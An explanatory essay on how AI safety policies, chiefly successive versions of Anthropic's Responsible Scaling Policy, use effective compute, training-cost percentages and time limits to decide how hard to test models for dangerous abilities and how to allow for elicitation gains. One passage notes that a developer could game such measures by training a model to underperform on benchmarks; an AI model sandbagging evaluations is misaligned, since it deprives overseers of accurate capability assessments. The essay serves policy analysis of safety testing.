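A curve solves the problem of choosing a budget, but only for one test at a time. Its horizontal axis also needs a single unit, and METR (2026) notes that comparing agents with people requires a common one such as dollars, which brings back the assumptions about wages and prices.

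A single number sometimes can't describe how a scaffold's score changes with its token budget. Suppose two scaffolds use the same model. The first scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 45% with 50 million, while the second scores 30% and 60% with the same budgets. If both scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget, the curves cross at about 5 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 1 million would choose the first scaffold and report 40%, but an attacker with 50 million tokens would choose the second and succeed on 60% of the tasks.

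## How safety policies have used these units

A developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities has to decide when to test again and how much effort to put into the tests. Companies have written rules for these decisions in dollars, percentages of training cost, months and effective compute. Effective compute is the most ambitious of these units because it combines larger training runs and better training methods in one figure.

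### How effective compute works

To estimate effective compute, a developer plots loss against the logarithm of training compute for several models of different sizes trained with the same older method. It then measures a new model's loss and uses the plot to estimate how much compute the older method would have needed to match it.

Suppose the older method's loss falls by 0.10 for every tenfold increase in compute. A new model uses twice as many FLOP as the largest model trained with that method, and its loss is 0.06 lower. The older method would have needed 10^(0.06/0.10), or about 4, times that model's compute to match the new loss, so effective compute has grown about fourfold. The extra FLOP account for a factor of 2 and the better method for the other factor of 2. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is calculated the same way, but for an enhancement instead of a change of training method.

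*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) advises regulators not to use effective compute for now. A regulator can know a model's ordinary training compute before the run starts, and the cloud provider can confirm it. Effective compute depends on performance, so nobody knows it until the model is trained, and forecasts are unreliable. To check the figure, an outsider may need secret details of the developer's training method, and publishing the figure could show competitors how fast the developer's algorithms are improving.

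A company could also game a measure of effective compute. If the measure rests on benchmarks, the company can choose tests on which its model does badly or train the model to underperform. Loss is harder to manipulate, but Heim and Koessler consider it no better a guide to risk than plain training compute. Researchers also disagree about which prompting techniques to allow during measurement. This makes the figure hard to interpret for elicitation, because the same model will seem to have more effective compute if it is allowed to reason step by step.

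These objections matter less inside a company, which has its own baseline models and can measure performance partway through a run. Heim and Koessler therefore think effective compute suits internal safety policies, and they cite Anthropic's as an example. However, a company that must pause training when effective compute gets too high has a reason to prefer a low estimate.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute for regulation. One of their reasons was that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. The recent growth of reinforcement learning has made that reason outdated. The EU AI Act's recitals instead include compute that a developer uses to enhance a model before deployment, such as for fine-tuning. Compute that an attacker uses for elicitation after release would not count.

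### One percent of the training cost

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a public commitment to match the company's safeguards to the danger of its models. Under version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023), a model reached AI Safety Level 3, which required much stronger security, if it had certain dangerous abilities immediately or could gain them through post-training work costing less than 1% of "the total training cost". This elicitation work included fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts.

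Anthropic didn't specify whether "cost" meant dollars or compute, though a later changelog calls the rule "1% of compute". The choice can determine whether work exceeds 1%. For a model that cost $10 million to train, the $121,000 of work in the earlier example is 1.2% of the training cost, but about 0.5% if engineer time is excluded. The allowance also grows with the model's training cost, while an attacker's resources don't. It would be $100,000 for the $10 million model and $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion.

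In the same document, Anthropic set a maximum inference budget of about $1,000 per attempt for its tests of autonomy, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's work at $125 an hour. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, so testing one task could cost $10,000. Evaluators were also supposed to raise the budget to allow for known improvements in elicitation that they had not yet implemented. A fixed $1,000 buys more tokens as prices fall. At the average token price in the $121,000 example, it buys about 1.6 billion.

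Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also aimed for a safety buffer, with the tests triggering restrictions at a sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous.

If the tests trigger at an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP, the danger begins at 6 × 10^25. A model just below 10^25 passes. By the next test it could be just below 4 × 10^25, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 for any elicitation technique that appears after the test. Most techniques in the 2023 survey had a CEG above 5.

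### Four times the compute or six months

Anthropic dropped both the 1% allowance and the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise buffer. In a review of the policy's first year (in the version history of Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. It also hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from these lapses to be low.

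Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains or the accumulation of six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The policy counted these methods in calendar time because "we do not yet have a metric" for their effect.

The footnotes show why Anthropic needed a measure based on time. It defined effective compute by the performance of "a pretrained model", so a better scaffold would not raise it. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but called this an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another metric. It linked to the survey by Davidson and colleagues for the range of elicitation methods, but didn't adopt their CEG as a measure of elicitation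 gains.

A clock counts a quiet six months the same as six months in which somebody invents reasoning models. Yet Anthropic did put a number on elicitation elsewhere in version 2.2. To define a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, it estimated the normal yearly growth of effective compute from 2018 to 2024 as

4.2 (more compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (post-training enhancements) ≈ 35

Two years of such progress in one year would be about 35², which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. It labels the 3 an informal estimate.

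At those rates, pretraining alone would multiply effective compute by about 12 a year and reach the fourfold threshold in just under seven months, so the two rules would trigger at about the same time. Six months of better elicitation would raise effective compute by a further factor of only about 1.7.

The weakness is that the two rules apply separately. A model with 3.5 times the effective compute and five months of better elicitation would trigger neither, although its combined gain is about 5.5-fold at Anthropic's rates. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment.

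### What replaced these rules in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer and a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the fourfold and six-month rules except in its changelog. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analyzed. It gives no number for this threshold, so an outsider can check whether a report came out on time, but not whether a particular model should have prompted a separate analysis.

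Effective compute still has a role in the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if the rate of progress in AI capabilities doubled and automation was a plausible cause. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold scaleup in a year. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since other inputs can limit it.

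A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Like METR's expenditure horizon, this test requires a wage and a price for compute. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Matching the attacker

After dropping the 1% rule, Anthropic set out to match the effort it expected from adversaries. Under version 2.2, its researchers had to show that they couldn't elicit dangerous results even with enough resources to "extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to assume that an attacker might steal the model, so they had to test versions without safety training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

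Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) also asks evaluators to match the resources of relevant attackers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, raters from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, gave this rule 75% but wanted figures on fine-tuning compute. The median overall score across the twelve companies was 18%. The scores reflect what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less in practice.

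Without such figures, nobody can tell how far evaluators have to extrapolate. Suppose a team's hacking score rose by 8 points as its spending grew from $12,100 to $121,000. If the trend continues, an attacker with $2 million would score about 10 points higher than the team. This assumes that the attacker splits the money between labor and compute in the same way, and that the score keeps rising smoothly. On AISI's simulated network, extrapolating from budgets below 30 million tokens would have wrongly predicted failure at any budget.

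Anthropic has described some attackers more fully. Version 2.2 of its safety policy considers people who have funding and up to a year to work on a biological or chemical weapon but lack specialized expertise. One person working full-time for a year has about 2,000 hours, four times as many as the engineers had in the $121,000 example, but would use them less well. Version 3.4 adds a program with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. Evaluators would still need to convert these descriptions into tokens and GPU-hours.

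### A buffer in compute equivalents

Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set compute thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future enhancements, measuring this buffer in "equivalent pre-training compute". They doubted that enhancements would let a model match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Soon afterward, reasoning training gave OpenAI's o1 an estimated compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9 on difficult science questions, which would have used up almost the whole buffer.

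Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it scores 60% on a hacking test, and models without enhancements gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A tenfold compute buffer is then worth 10 points, so restrictions start at 50%. A model that scores 49% stays unrestricted. If later enhancements have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 8, they add about 9 points and the model reaches 58%, still below the dangerous level.

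If someone built a scaffold that added 22 points on the hacking test, a CEG of about 158, and almost nothing on other tests, the model would score 71% on the hacking test, well above the dangerous level. A company that tracks an average across many tests would still believe it had most of its buffer left.

To allow for that scaffold, restrictions would have had to start at 38%. In compute terms, if plain models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, the company would have to restrict every model above about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, though most of them might never become dangerous. If the company measured the buffer on the hacking test, it could see how much of the buffer each new technique uses up, but it still wouldn't know in advance how large the buffer needs to be.

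### Forecasting the gains

The size of a buffer should depend on how quickly enhancements improve. Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024), in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate this for SaferAI's work on risk assessment. They were interested in models whose weights are public or stolen, because others can keep improving these models and nobody can recall them.

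They started with published CEGs, mostly from Davidson and colleagues, and adjusted each for a hypothetical "average task". A technique that helped with only one of five kinds of task, such as mathematics or coding, counted for about a fifth of its CEG. For example, they put the CEG of WebGPT's browsing tools at 20 on question answering and multiplied it by two-fifths to get 8. This is a doubtful way to average multiples, because a technique with no effect has a CEG of 1, and multiplying that by two-fifths would imply that it does harm. Raising 20 to the power of two-fifths would avoid this problem and give about 3.3.

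They then combined techniques within each of five categories, using guesses about how much the techniques overlapped. To combine the categories, they sorted the totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and calculated

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

where M is a constant between 0 and 1 that makes each further category count for less. With M at 0.6, their category totals for late 2023 give a combined CEG of about 45,000. With M at 0.3 it is about 1,200, and with M at 0.8 about 2.4 million.

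With M at 0.6, the total grew about tenfold a year. Their range for M gives growth of 4-fold to 40-fold a year, and they ask readers not to take the estimate too seriously. A tenfold buffer would last about a year at the central rate, 20 months at the lowest rate and less than 8 months at the highest. At Anthropic's informal rate of threefold a year, it would last about 25 months.

Lifland and colleagues call the "average task" ill-defined, and their adjustments for selective reporting of results were guesses.

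They also have doubts about the CEG itself over long periods. It is unclear whether the larger plain model in the comparison should differ only in compute, or whether its developer may also adapt the training method to the larger scale. The gain may also have a ceiling, since they think no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

They recommend experiments that keep the model fixed, add enhancements in different combinations, and track raw scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy asked for something similar, an informal forecast of how a model would score on the same tasks at the next round of testing.
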